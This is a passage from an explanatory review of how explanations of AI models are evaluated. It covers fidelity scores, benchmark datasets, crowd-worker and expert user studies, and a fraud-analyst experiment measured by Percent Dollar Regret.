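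OT is the lowest total cost of moving the importance onto F, and δ is the greatest distance between any two pixels. A map that highlights the pixels next to the shape therefore gets a better distance score than one that highlights the opposite corner, though both have a precision of zero.

Clark and colleagues report that popular methods often struggle to beat random explanations on such data, and can do worse than simple edge detection. A major cause is suppressor variables, which are inputs that have no statistical relation to the right answer but help the model cancel out noise. For example, a model might use background pixels to estimate the brightness of a photograph, then correct for it. *Feature salience* (2026) also says that attribution methods necessarily assign importance to such inputs.

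Whether that credit is a mistake depends on what the user wants to know. The model does use the background pixels, so an explanation that highlights them may describe the model correctly and still lose points on EXACT. Clark and colleagues counter that users may wrongly conclude that the background is related to the disease or object in question. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that other researchers have criticised fixed answers for ignoring the model being explained. A scientist who wants to know which parts of a scan distinguish two diseases has good reason to use EXACT's scores, but a developer who wants to know what the model is doing might be better served by a deletion test.

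### Two scores called AUC

AUC stands for "area under the curve", and papers on explanations use it for two unrelated scores. The first rates the predictive model and equals the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

A model with a high AUC can still be bad at filling a short list. Suppose an agency has records on 10,000 people, of whom 500 are true cases, and can help 100. Model A spreads the 500 cases evenly over its top 2,000 ranks. Model B puts 60 cases in its top 100 and orders everyone else at random. Model A has the higher AUC, about 0.92 compared with 0.56, but its top 100 includes only about 25 true cases.

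| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| True cases among the 100 people helped | 25 | 60 |

Model A's top 2,000 include 1,500 non-cases. The average case ranks below half of these, or 750, so it outranks 8,750 of the 9,500 non-cases, or 92%. Model B ranks its top 60 cases above almost every non-case, but the other 440 outrank only about half, which brings the average down to 56%. An agency that chose by AUC would pick model A and reach 35 fewer people who needed help than with model B. Real models rarely differ this sharply, and often the model with the higher AUC also has the better short list. But the agency can check the short list directly by measuring precision at 100, the share of true cases in the top 100.

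The second AUC, the area under a deletion or insertion curve, rates an explanation and does not use the true outcomes. For deletion, a lower value is better. An explanation could have an excellent deletion score because it describes model A accurately, but that would not make model A any better for the agency.

### Benchmark datasets and an agency's data

Four datasets that researchers often use give an idea of what these tests involve:

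| Dataset | Contents | Cases | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Images of handwritten digits | 70,000 | 784 pixels |
| Adult income | US census records from 1994, used to predict an income above $50,000 | 48,842 | 14 |
| German credit | Bank customers from the 1970s, used to predict loan repayment | 1,000 | 20 |
| COMPAS | Defendants in Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending | About 7,000 | Roughly ten in common use |

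Researchers still test new methods on data of this size. *A New Technique for AI Explainability using Feature Association Map* (2026) used eight public datasets, each with 107 to 5,474 cases and at most 31 features. *ExplainBench* (2025), a framework that scores SHAP, LIME and a counterfactual method for fidelity, sparsity and stability, includes COMPAS and Adult income as "real-world, ethically charged datasets". Both contain records of real people, but an agency's data differ from them in several ways.

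An agency trains a model on past cases and uses it on future ones, when policing, the economy or the agency's own rules may have changed. Benchmark tests usually use cross-validation, which splits the cases at random. With dated records, a random split can train the model on events from 2025 and test it on events from 2024. The Adult income dataset covers a single year, so it can't be used to test whether an explanation still holds after conditions change.

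Information from after the event can leak from an agency's raw records into the training data, like the case status in the police example. A public dataset is a finished table with fixed columns, so a fidelity score on it does not show whether the explanation would help anyone find a leak.

Most benchmarks are single tables, but an agency usually has to join records from several sources, each with its own gaps and errors. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* uses linked databases, which are closer to an agency's data in this respect.

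An agency that counts 100 kinds of event over four time periods and at four geographical levels already has 1,600 inputs. Many of them overlap, since a jail booking in the past six months also counts as one in the past year. An explanation may then split the credit among several versions of the same fact, or fill a list of five reasons with them. The Adult income dataset has this problem only to a small degree. It records education twice, once as a category and once as a number.

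Benchmark scores usually average over all test cases, but staff who can act on only a few cases read explanations only for those near the top of a ranked list. Amarasinghe and colleagues mention a housing team that could inspect about 300 buildings a month. If staff review the top 100 of 10,000 people, a method could explain all 100 cases incorrectly and the other 9,900 correctly, and still have an average accuracy of 99%.

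Amarasinghe and colleagues accept that the Adult income, German credit and COMPAS datasets have some connection to the real world, but consider them much less rich and complex than most agencies' data, particularly in their patterns over time and place.

The datasets also have faults. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues criticise Adult's arbitrary income threshold of $50,000, which only about a quarter of people, and one in nine women, exceeded in 1994. Grömping (2019), in *South German Credit Data*, found serious errors in the code table for German credit. Single men share a code with women who are not single, so nobody can recover a customer's sex from the data, and an explanation based on sex is meaningless. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the journalists who compiled the COMPAS data had correctly applied a two-year cutoff to non-reoffenders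 but kept some reoffenders who fell outside it. This raised the apparent reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. A faithful explanation of a model trained on these data will reproduce such errors.

Scores from one dataset may not carry over even to another benchmark. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) measured how well attributions ranked the inputs, on a scale where random attributions score about 0. SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 on a dataset of Californian house prices, but they scored 0.29 and 0.31 on a dataset of wine quality with 11 correlated chemical measurements. An agency with hundreds of correlated inputs might not get the higher scores.

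### Whether correct explanations are better understood

The case for fidelity scores rests partly on the assumption that people understand a model better when its explanations are more correct. Baer and colleagues tested this by varying only the correctness of explanations. They recruited 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree through Prolific and showed them line charts that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each chart was a random wiggle with a planted peak for class A or valley for class B. The wiggles were about as large as the planted feature, which made it hard to see.

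A coloured band marked the part of the chart on which the AI had based its decision. One group saw bands in exactly the right place. The other three groups saw bands shifted sideways, so that they overlapped the right place by 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants practised on 20 charts with feedback, then did forward simulation without feedback on 20 more, where guessing would get half right.

| Correctness of the explanation | Participants | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who could describe the real pattern |
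|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Predictions were clearly worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%. Going from 70% to 55% made little further difference, and the researchers could rule out a drop of ten percentage points or more. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive because the true effect could plausibly be anything from a drop of 15 points to a gain of 2. The experiment shows that large errors matter, but not whether people would notice the smaller differences that often separate methods on a leaderboard.

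Even perfect explanations helped only some people. In the 100% group, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% of the predictions right, while many others did little better than chance. Nearly half of those 23 could not describe the pattern correctly. The band showed participants where to look without identifying the pattern. A perfect correctness score would therefore have been a poor guide to whether a given participant understood the AI.

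The experiment used a simulated AI with one simple rule and tested only one kind of error, a shift in position. Nobody knows what deletion score would correspond to an overlap of 85%. The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether the 70% bands were useless or misleading. Participants had no other information, which probably made correctness matter more than it would for an expert who knows the subject and can see the rest of the file.

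Baer and colleagues report that earlier studies, which compared real explanation methods, found an even weaker link. Colin and colleagues found no clear relationship between correctness scores and people's ability to predict a model's output, and on some image datasets people made worse predictions with the more correct explanations. But the methods in those studies also differed in how complex their explanations looked, so differences in correctness may not have caused these results.

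### Different criteria for different uses

People want more from an explanation than fidelity. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey in which 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 crowd workers, most of whom knew little about the subject, rated 12 criteria from 1 to 5 for several uses. The crowd workers had experience of investing and answered questions about an AI that gives investment advice.

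Faithfulness had the highest average overall (4.31). It mattered most for auditing a model (4.66) and less for assessing what a system can do (4.10), where people put ease of understanding first. Completeness, or whether the explanation covers everything the AI uses, scored 4.28 for auditing but 3.34 for supporting a decision. Stability mattered most to people who wanted to improve a model or learn about the subject. A ranking of methods that gives each score a fixed weight will therefore suit some users better than others.

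Respondents also gave high ratings to explanations that reveal their own limits (4.27) and the model's uncertainty (4.20). Liao and colleagues knew of no established way to measure whether an explanation conveys uncertainty. Their survey records opinions from a small sample, and people who use explanations at work might need something else.

Fidelity scores are still necessary because people can like an explanation that is wrong. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 37% of the participants who saw the least correct explanations agreed that they understood how the AI worked, even though that group did barely better than chance. *RISE* argues for automatic scores because people cannot see a model's decision process, and so cannot judge whether an explanation gives the true cause of a decision.

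According to Shanklin and colleagues, an unfaithful explanation can lead a clinician to accept a diagnosis on the wrong grounds or a developer to correct the wrong part of a model. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) adds that incorrect explanations can misinform regulators. When lenders in the United States refuse someone credit, they must give the principal reasons on which they actually based the decision. An applicant who receives a clear, plausible and false reason may spend a year paying off the wrong debt. Comparing the stated reasons with the model's behaviour could reveal the mistake, but a survey of satisfied applicants would not.

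## Experiments with crowd workers on simplified tasks

To find out whether an explanation helps people, researchers have to test it on them, and most use crowd workers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviews 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice, 20 of which used crowd workers or other laypeople. The pattern is similar for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a model. According to *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), at least 62% of studies of these maps used laypeople, mostly from Mechanical Turk, and 9% used domain experts.

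### From recruitment to results

*Beyond Recommender* (2024) followed a common procedure. Participants recruited through Prolific gave their consent, filled in a questionnaire about themselves, worked through a tutorial and practised on one example. Only those who answered every question about the instructions correctly went on to the main task. For each of its 20 cases, they made a prediction, received help from an AI and made a final prediction. They then completed an exit survey about the experience. After discarding inattentive participants, the researchers had 140 responses from people who spent about 20 minutes and earned an average of $12 an hour.

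Studies differ more in what they measure than in how they recruit. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) collected only opinions. It compared two ways of explaining why an AI had marked a product review as fake or genuine, using Prolific participants as "proxy users" for online shoppers. One explanation highlighted influential words in the review. In the other, ChatGPT gave reasons in plain language, based on a list of cues that people use to spot fakes. Participants saw both explanations for each of six reviews and answered 13 questions about which was better, on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (plain language much better). Participants preferred the plain language on every measure, on average, with mean scores of 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.22 for trust and 1.20 for help with the decision. But the study did not measure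 whether either explanation helped people spot fakes. ChatGPT had also classified all six reviews correctly, so participants never saw it give persuasive reasons for a wrong answer.

*Transferable XAI* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2026) tested whether people can apply their understanding of one model (of diabetes risk, for example) to a related one (of heart disease risk). It measured performance as well as opinions. The 400 Prolific participants spent a median of 71 minutes and received £7.00, plus a median bonus of £1.24 for accurate answers. For the second model, they were randomly assigned to receive no explanation, the first model's explanation, a separate explanation of the second model, or an explanation of how each input's weight changed between the two. In each of 20 trials, participants estimated a model's output, saw any explanation their group received, revised the estimate and then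 learned the right answer. Afterwards they had to recall the weights.

People who saw how the weights changed were best at judging how much more or less each input mattered to the second model. On the health task, the groups differed clearly in how well they remembered the second model's weights but not in how helpful they rated the explanations, so ratings alone would have missed the benefit.

### Predicting what a model will do

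The trials in that experiment are a version of forward simulation. The method suits laypeople because they only have to predict what the model will output, not who will actually develop heart disease. But a careless design makes the task too easy. LIME's weights, for example, come with a predicted probability, so a participant who sees the explanation for a case can often infer the model's output from that number. Participants can also score well by predicting the true outcome, because a good model is usually right.

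In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed their tests to rule out both shortcuts. Participants studied 16 cases with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on new cases. Next they studied the same 16 cases with explanations added, and tried the new cases again. The model was wrong on half of the new cases, so participants who predicted the correct answer instead of the model's output would have scored only 50%. The researchers also used counterfactual simulation, in which participants see a case, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the model's output on a changed version of the case. The participants, tested in person, were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics.

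Hase and Bansal tested five explanation methods on film reviews and the Adult income data, and found statistically significant benefits in only two of 20 comparisons. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points. A method that compares each case with a typical example raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points, with a similar margin. Even these results are uncertain, because chance alone would make about one in 20 comparisons look significant. No group repeated the test without explanations, so some of the gain may also have come from practice.

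### Apartment prices

People who can predict a model's output are not necessarily better at using the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) showed this in four experiments in which a total of 3,800 Mechanical Turk workers estimated apartment prices in New York. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, who each received a flat $2.50. Some had no model to help them. The rest saw a model that used either two or eight facts about the apartment, with its formula either visible or hidden. The predictions were the same in every version, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation. The simpler formula was:

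Price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing the model's prediction. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model with its formula hidden, even though following it would have made their estimates more accurate.

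The researchers then showed everyone an unusual apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000, or $1,516,000, which is too high because the model adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not, even though participants had done best at forward simulation with the most understandable model.

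A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average, gave the same results. In a third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the harm from the visible formula disappeared. The researchers suspected that the formula had distracted people from the strange layout. To test this, they ran a fourth experiment with 800 people and showed some of them a message that the layout was unusual. People who saw the formula again did worse when there was no message, but there was no significant difference when there was one.

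This series is a good argument for using crowd workers. The researchers found an unexpected effect, repeated it, noticed when it disappeared and tested a possible cause, each time with hundreds of new, randomly assigned participants. This would have been impossible with the three analysts in Amarasinghe's fraud experiment. The third experiment also tested whether people follow advice more closely when they believe it comes from a human expert, and found no difference. For studying general mechanisms like these, a large sample matters more than professional participants, although the results may not apply to every profession.

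### Predicting the AI's answer and making the decision

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a proxy task with the decision it was supposed to represent. Both used the same 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. The researchers made the AI wrong on a quarter of the meals.

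Participants who received explanations saw one kind for half of the meals and another kind for the rest. One kind showed four other plates that the AI had classed as similar, so that people could draw their own conclusions. The other listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised. Either kind could reveal an error, for instance if the AI had mistaken beets for bacon.

In the proxy task, a forward simulation, participants predicted the AI's decision from the true fat content and the explanation. The researchers recruited 200 Mechanical Turk workers, paid them $2 each for about seven minutes of work, and kept the data from 183.

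In the decision task, another 113 workers received $5 each for about ten minutes, and 102 remained in the analysis. They had to judge the fat content themselves. The researchers randomly gave 18 of them no AI, 19 the AI's recommendation alone, and 65 the recommendation with explanations. People without the AI were right 46% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The recommendation alone raised this to 68%, and explanations raised it to 74%. Someone who had accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%.

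The two tasks gave different pictures of the explanations:

| Task | Measure | Example plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the AI's answer | Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| | Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| | Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Judge the meal | Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| | Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| | Average trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
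| | Share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |

On the proxy task, people did equally well with both explanations but trusted and preferred the example plates. When they had to judge the meals, they trusted and preferred the ingredient list, yet caught more of the AI's errors with the example plates. Neither their performance on the proxy task nor the trust and preference they expressed while judging the meals predicted which explanation would help them catch more errors.

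Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from mental effort. Predicting an AI's answer from an explanation requires studying the explanation, but a person judging a meal can ignore it and accept the AI's recommendation. Participants in the proxy task found the ingredient lists slightly more demanding, and the researchers suspect that people in the decision task avoided this work by trusting the AI.

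A third study unexpectedly supported this idea. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, thought aloud while doing the decision task in person. Eight preferred the example plates, and ten found them easier to understand. These results resembled those of the proxy task rather than those of the decision task. Having to talk about the explanations probably made people pay more attention to them. Interviewers who ask users to think aloud may therefore overestimate how carefully people read explanations at work.

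The researchers compared only two kinds of explanation, and each participant saw only three meals per kind on which the AI was wrong. They also ran the two tasks as separate experiments with different pay, rather than assigning people to a task at random. They did repeat both experiments with almost the same design and got the same main results. Still, a designer who relied on preferences from the proxy task would have picked the example plates, which were better for catching errors. The study shows that proxy tasks can mislead, but it doesn't measure how often.

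The experiment also had no domain experts. Buçinca and colleagues call the decision task "actual" because ordinary people might use such a tool to judge their own meals. But the participants were crowd workers looking at photographs of food they were not going to eat, so the result is weak evidence of how a dietitian would use the explanations.

### What people say about trust

Other experiments also found gaps between how people rate an explanation and how much it helps them. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. On the income data, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 went with a change of between −2.6 and +5.3 points in participants' accuracy, so the link was weak or absent. An explanation that combined several methods received one of the highest average ratings, 5.1, but improved accuracy on these data by only 0.3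 points.

In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment, people who saw the two-input formula were 0.25 points more confident in the model, on a five-point scale, than people who saw the eight-input black box, but they did not follow the model's predictions any more closely. The difference in confidence was no longer significant when the researchers repeated the experiment.

Separate ratings may not measure separate things. In Naveed and colleagues' study, satisfaction and understandability correlated at 0.99, and trust and help with the decision at 0.96. Participants seem to have answered most of the questions from one overall impression, so six favourable scores from such a survey provide much less evidence than six independent measures would.

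Researchers can measure reliance directly instead. One way is to ask for an estimate before and after people see the model's prediction, and calculate the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

If someone first values an apartment at $800,000, sees a model's prediction of $1,000,000 and changes the estimate to $900,000, the weight given to the prediction is 0.5. A higher weight is good only if the model is right. The test therefore has to include cases where the model is wrong, and researchers have to analyze those cases separately.

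Ratings are still useful because people may refuse to adopt a tool that they distrust or find confusing, even if it would help them. Buçinca and colleagues recommend collecting opinions alongside measures of performance.

### The same task with factory workers and crowd workers

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, gave the same task to professionals and to crowd workers. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 employees with an average of 13.8 years of work experience checked 200 images of circuit boards for defects such as missing components. Everyone saw a quality score from an AI, and a random half also saw a heatmap of where the AI detected possible defects. The researchers repeated the experiment with Mechanical Turk workers.

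They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of two shares: the good products that people approved and the defective ones that they rejected.

| | Factory workers | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| People in the comparison | 48 | 288 |
| Gain in balanced accuracy from heatmaps | 7.7 points | 5.8 points |
| Gain in share of defects found | 11.0 points | 10.4 points |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled, with heatmaps | 96.9% | 79.1% |
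| "Useful in my job" from 1 to 7, without heatmaps | 5.27 | 5.79 |
| "Useful in my job" from 1 to 7, with heatmaps | 5.23 | 6.07 |

Heatmaps helped both groups, and the difference between gains of 7.7 and 5.8 points is well within the margin of error. The heatmaps did not significantly change how long either group took. A company that had tested them only on crowd workers would have correctly expected them to help in the factory.

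But the crowd workers' results poorly predicted how often factory workers would catch the AI's mistakes. Even without heatmaps, factory workers overruled 86.4% of its wrong predictions, a higher share than crowd workers overruled with heatmaps. These percentages are based on very few images, since the AI's accuracy implies it was wrong on only five of the 200.

Crowd workers, who had to imagine that they worked in a factory, rated the AI as more useful with heatmaps, but the factory workers did not, even though heatmaps had clearly improved their work.

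The agreement on the main result may not extend to other jobs. The factory workers could compare each image with a picture of a faultless product, so much of the task was spotting differences, which most people can do. Reading a bank's transaction history or a patient's file takes knowledge that people cannot gain from a short tutorial.

### Careless participants and AI-written answers

Researchers expect some crowd workers not to make an effort. Buçinca and colleagues removed about 9% of their participants for failing questions such as "What color is the sky?", and Naveed and colleagues removed 26 of 192 (14%) for failing attention checks. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by recruiting only workers with approval ratings above 97%. They cite several studies in which workers with good reputations provided data comparable to data from commercial panels and university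 participants.

The factory experiment allows a direct comparison of crowd workers and factory workers. Senoner and colleagues excluded 100 of the 388 crowd workers (26%) in the groups with AI, mostly because they ran out of time or approved every product. They excluded 8 of 56 factory workers (14%) for the same reasons. About 11% of the crowd workers approved everything, compared with 4% of the factory workers. The conclusion was the same with the careless participants included, when the gain from heatmaps was 6.3 points.

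AI has made it harder to ensure that crowd workers' answers are their own. A question about the colour of the sky catches people who click at random, but not someone who copies the questions into a chatbot, or a program that fills in the whole survey. This is a bigger concern for newer studies, since the experiments on meals and apartment prices took place before ChatGPT came out in 2022. Workers could easily use a chatbot to write their comments. They could also use one for forward simulation, because a chatbot that can see the weights can do the arithmetic, and a bonus for accuracy makes this more tempting. The researcher would then be measuring how well a chatbot understands the explanation. Testing people in person, as Hase and Bansal did, largely prevents this but makes large samples much more expensive.

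### What a crowd worker lacks

Even a careful and honest crowd worker differs from a professional in ways that could change the result.

To challenge a model, people need enough domain knowledge to form their own idea of the right answer. The participants who judged meals without an AI did no better than chance, so those who received its advice had little knowledge with which to contest it. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) observed 20 professionals as they analysed data with an AI agent. The experts broke plans into steps, directed the agent and questioned its output, while the novices pasted in its output and accepted it. Crowd studies may therefore exaggerate how readily professionals would accept a wrong answer.

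Many researchers avoid the need for expert participants by choosing tasks that anyone can do. In 69% of the studies of saliency maps, the images were easy for laypeople to classify. That makes the comparison fair to the participants, but it excludes cases where an expert would notice that the model's reason makes no sense.

*Stakes.* A Mechanical Turk worker who overpriced an apartment by half a million dollars still received the full $2.50. Wang and colleagues offered a bonus of three pence for each accurate estimate. An accuracy bonus can encourage effort, but it does not put workers in the position of an inspector who will have to explain why a child was left in a house with lead paint. But more serious consequences do not guarantee more careful thought. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that people take mental shortcuts even in medical diagnosis.

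Professionals learn on the job which mistakes matter most. Senoner and colleagues also tested radiologists, who found about 90% of lung lesions with or without heatmaps, while the AI alone found 71%. Senoner and colleagues attribute this to caution, since missing a lesion is worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. A crowd worker might treat the two errors as equally bad. Professionals also form habits in how they use the tool. Someone who sees 24 explanations in ten minutes may read them all, but an analyst who sees thousands may stop looking at them, and a short experiment cannot detect that.

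*Time pressure.* Crowd workers often hurry because they earn more per hour if they finish sooner. Professionals hurry because other cases are waiting, though they may be able to set a difficult one aside. Researchers can imitate a deadline more easily than they can supply expertise. The factory experiment allowed 35 minutes for 200 images in both versions, or about ten seconds each. Naveed and colleagues describe online shoppers as making quick judgements under time pressure, but they used a timer to keep participants on each review for at least two minutes. Long written explanations might do less well with someone who glances at a review for five seconds.

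These differences matter less when the intended users are members of the public. In Naveed and colleagues' sample, 93% frequently read reviews before buying, so the participants were real online shoppers. Crowd workers can even be the intended professional users. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) had Mechanical Turk workers judge the sentiment of short texts with AI advice, and acknowledged that the workers may have prioritized speed. But companies pay data labelers in much the same way, so those labelers have the same reason to hurry.

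The shoppers in Naveed and colleagues' study were suitable participants, but they were not trying to buy anything, and a wrong judgement had no consequences for them. Researchers could run a more informative experiment by recruiting the same people through Prolific, giving each of them a small budget, and testing whether explanations change which products they buy when some of the reviews are fake.

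## Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

Two experiments tested explanations on professional analysts who review online payments for fraud. They are unusually easy to compare because both used real orders from the same merchant, the same risk model and the same three analysts. Jesus, Bento and colleagues ran the original experiment at the fraud detection company Feedzai and the University of Porto, and reported it in *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021). Amarasinghe's team, which included several of the same researchers, repeated it with a more realistic design and found no evidence that the explanations helped.

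### The analysts' job

The merchant's model is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It gives every order a fraud score from 0 to 1,000. The merchant automatically approves orders that score below 500 (82.1% of the total) and declines those that score above 617 (3.2%). Analysts review the orders in between, called the review band, along with some that the merchant's own rules flag. They therefore spend most of their time on borderline cases.

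For each order, the analysts see the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the history of the card or account, and technical details such as the customer's browser, device and approximate location. In both experiments, each explanation listed the six inputs that contributed most to the score, with those that raised it in red and those that lowered it in green.

The researchers tested LIME, a version of SHAP for decision trees, and TreeInterpreter, another attribution method for decision trees. They used the same layout for all three so that analysts would not favour one for its appearance. The orders dated from autumn 2019, and the researchers already knew which ones were fraudulent.

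### The 2021 experiment

Jesus and colleagues showed analysts only the order details in the first stage, added the score in the second, and added an explanation in the third. Each set of conditions, or arm, had its own orders. Comparing the explanation arms with the score-only arm isolates the effect of adding explanations. The analysts could only approve or decline each order, and the researchers selected the orders so that half were fraudulent.

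| What analysts saw | Orders | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Good orders declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

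With the score, analysts made decisions 15 seconds faster on average, but their accuracy fell from 62% to 51%, about what a coin toss would achieve. The fall had a p-value of 0.08, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. That is statistically significant under the 0.10 threshold used in both experiments, which is looser than the more common 0.05.

Analysts approved roughly three-quarters or more of the orders in every arm, so they missed most of the frauds. They may have been expecting the much lower fraud rate of their normal work.

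The three methods often gave different reasons for the same score. On average, 53% of the inputs listed by SHAP and TreeInterpreter matched, compared with only 23.5% for LIME and TreeInterpreter. LIME's explanations were also repetitive. They used just 34 of the 111 available inputs, and one input appeared in 89.7% of them. Analysts rated LIME lower than the other two for helping them decide faster, and they were slower with it than with TreeInterpreter. Jesus and colleagues suspected that the repetition put the analysts off.

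### A more realistic design

Amarasinghe's team wanted a test with a real task, real data, real users and a sound way of drawing conclusions. The 2021 experiment already had much of this, but the team thought that its artificial fraud rate and its reliance on accuracy could give misleading results. They changed several other things at the same time:

| | 2021 experiment | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
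| Share of orders that were fraudulent | 50% | 15%, the actual rate in the review band |
| Main measure of correct decisions | Accuracy and related rates | Percent Dollar Regret |
| Analysts' options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate |
| Placebo explanations | None | Random and irrelevant |
| Orders per arm | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Questions after each decision | Only about explanations | The same in every arm |
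| Interviews | None | With all three analysts |

In their normal work, analysts can escalate an order by passing it to a senior analyst, who may research the customer online or contact them directly. Escalation usually leads to the right decision but takes much longer.

### Percent Dollar Regret

Accuracy gives an error on a $10 order the same weight as one on a $1,000 order, and a missed fraud the same weight as a blocked legitimate customer. Percent Dollar Regret measures the revenue a merchant loses through wrong decisions, as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned.

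Suppose a customer places a legitimate order worth v. If the analyst approves it, the merchant earns v now and expects to earn λ × v from the same customer later. If the analyst declines it, the merchant loses the current sale with probability β, because the customer may pay with another card, and loses the future sales with probability δ, because the customer may leave for good. The expected loss from declining is (β + δλ) × v, which is only part of the (1 + λ) × v expected from approving.

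Declining a fraudulent order earns nothing and costs nothing. Approving one costs α × v. The merchant has to refund the cardholder, loses the item and pays a surcharge. Over time, lax checks also attract more fraud and may bring penalties from card processors.

Regret = [Σ (β + δλ)v over good orders declined + Σ αv over frauds approved] / Σ (1 + λ)v over all good orders

Amarasinghe's team chose the values from the merchant's data and from conversations with the analysts after the experiment. They set λ at 3, because customers returned an average of 2.3 times in a year and the team wanted to count several years. They set δ at 0.1, because the merchant was confident of keeping its customers. The data could not show how often a declined customer paid another way, so they set β at 0.5. The analysts said that missing a fraud was worse than blocking a good order, which led to an α of 3. (The paper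 lists it as −3, but it has to enter the formula as a positive cost.)

For a $100 order, these values give:

| Decision | Good order | Fraudulent order |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Earns $400 | Loses $300 |
| Decline | Earns $320, which is $80 less | $0 |

An analyst who wants to maximise accuracy should decline an order only if it is more likely to be fraudulent than not. To minimise regret, the analyst should decline it whenever the chance of fraud is above 80 / (80 + 300), or about 21%.

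An analyst can score well on accuracy and badly on regret. If 85 of 100 orders worth $100 each are good and 15 are fraudulent, an analyst who approves them all is 85% accurate. The frauds cost 15 × $300 = $4,500, and perfect decisions would have earned 85 × $400 = $34,000, so regret is about 13%. In the follow-up, the highest accuracy in any arm was 83.2% and the worst regret was 11.6%. If order values were equal, an analyst who approved every order would therefore have beaten every arm on accuracy and done worse than all of them on regret.

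Regret alone can also be misleading. The team assumed that senior analysts always get escalated orders right, so an analyst who escalated everything would have no regret. To account for this, they added ten minutes to the decision time for each escalated order. A low regret is therefore a good result only if the decision time is also reasonable.

Some of the values are rough guesses, so the team recalculated regret with many other combinations. For example, they varied the cost of a missed fraud from one to six times the order's value. No combination produced a significant difference in regret between any two arms.

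### Results of the follow-up

The last column of the table estimates how long the analysts themselves spent on an average order, calculated from the published figures by subtracting the ten-minute penalties.

| What analysts saw | Regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Good orders declined | Escalated | Average time | Time without penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 s | 44 s |
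| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 s | 38 s |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 s | 48 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 s | 49 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 s | 42 s |
| With random reasons | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 s | 49 s |
| With irrelevant reasons | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 s | 53 s |

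The score cut the average decision time from 79 to 51 seconds, mostly because analysts settled more orders themselves and escalated fewer than half as many. Escalation penalties added about 35 seconds to the average order without the score and 13 seconds with it, so the analysts' own time fell by only about 6 seconds. The size of the total saving therefore depends heavily on the ten-minute estimate.

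The score also raised accuracy by almost six percentage points, but regret barely changed. Analysts declined fewer good orders and caught about the same share of frauds. In a batch of 100 orders worth $100 each, declining about six fewer good orders saves around $460, while catching two more frauds would have saved $600.

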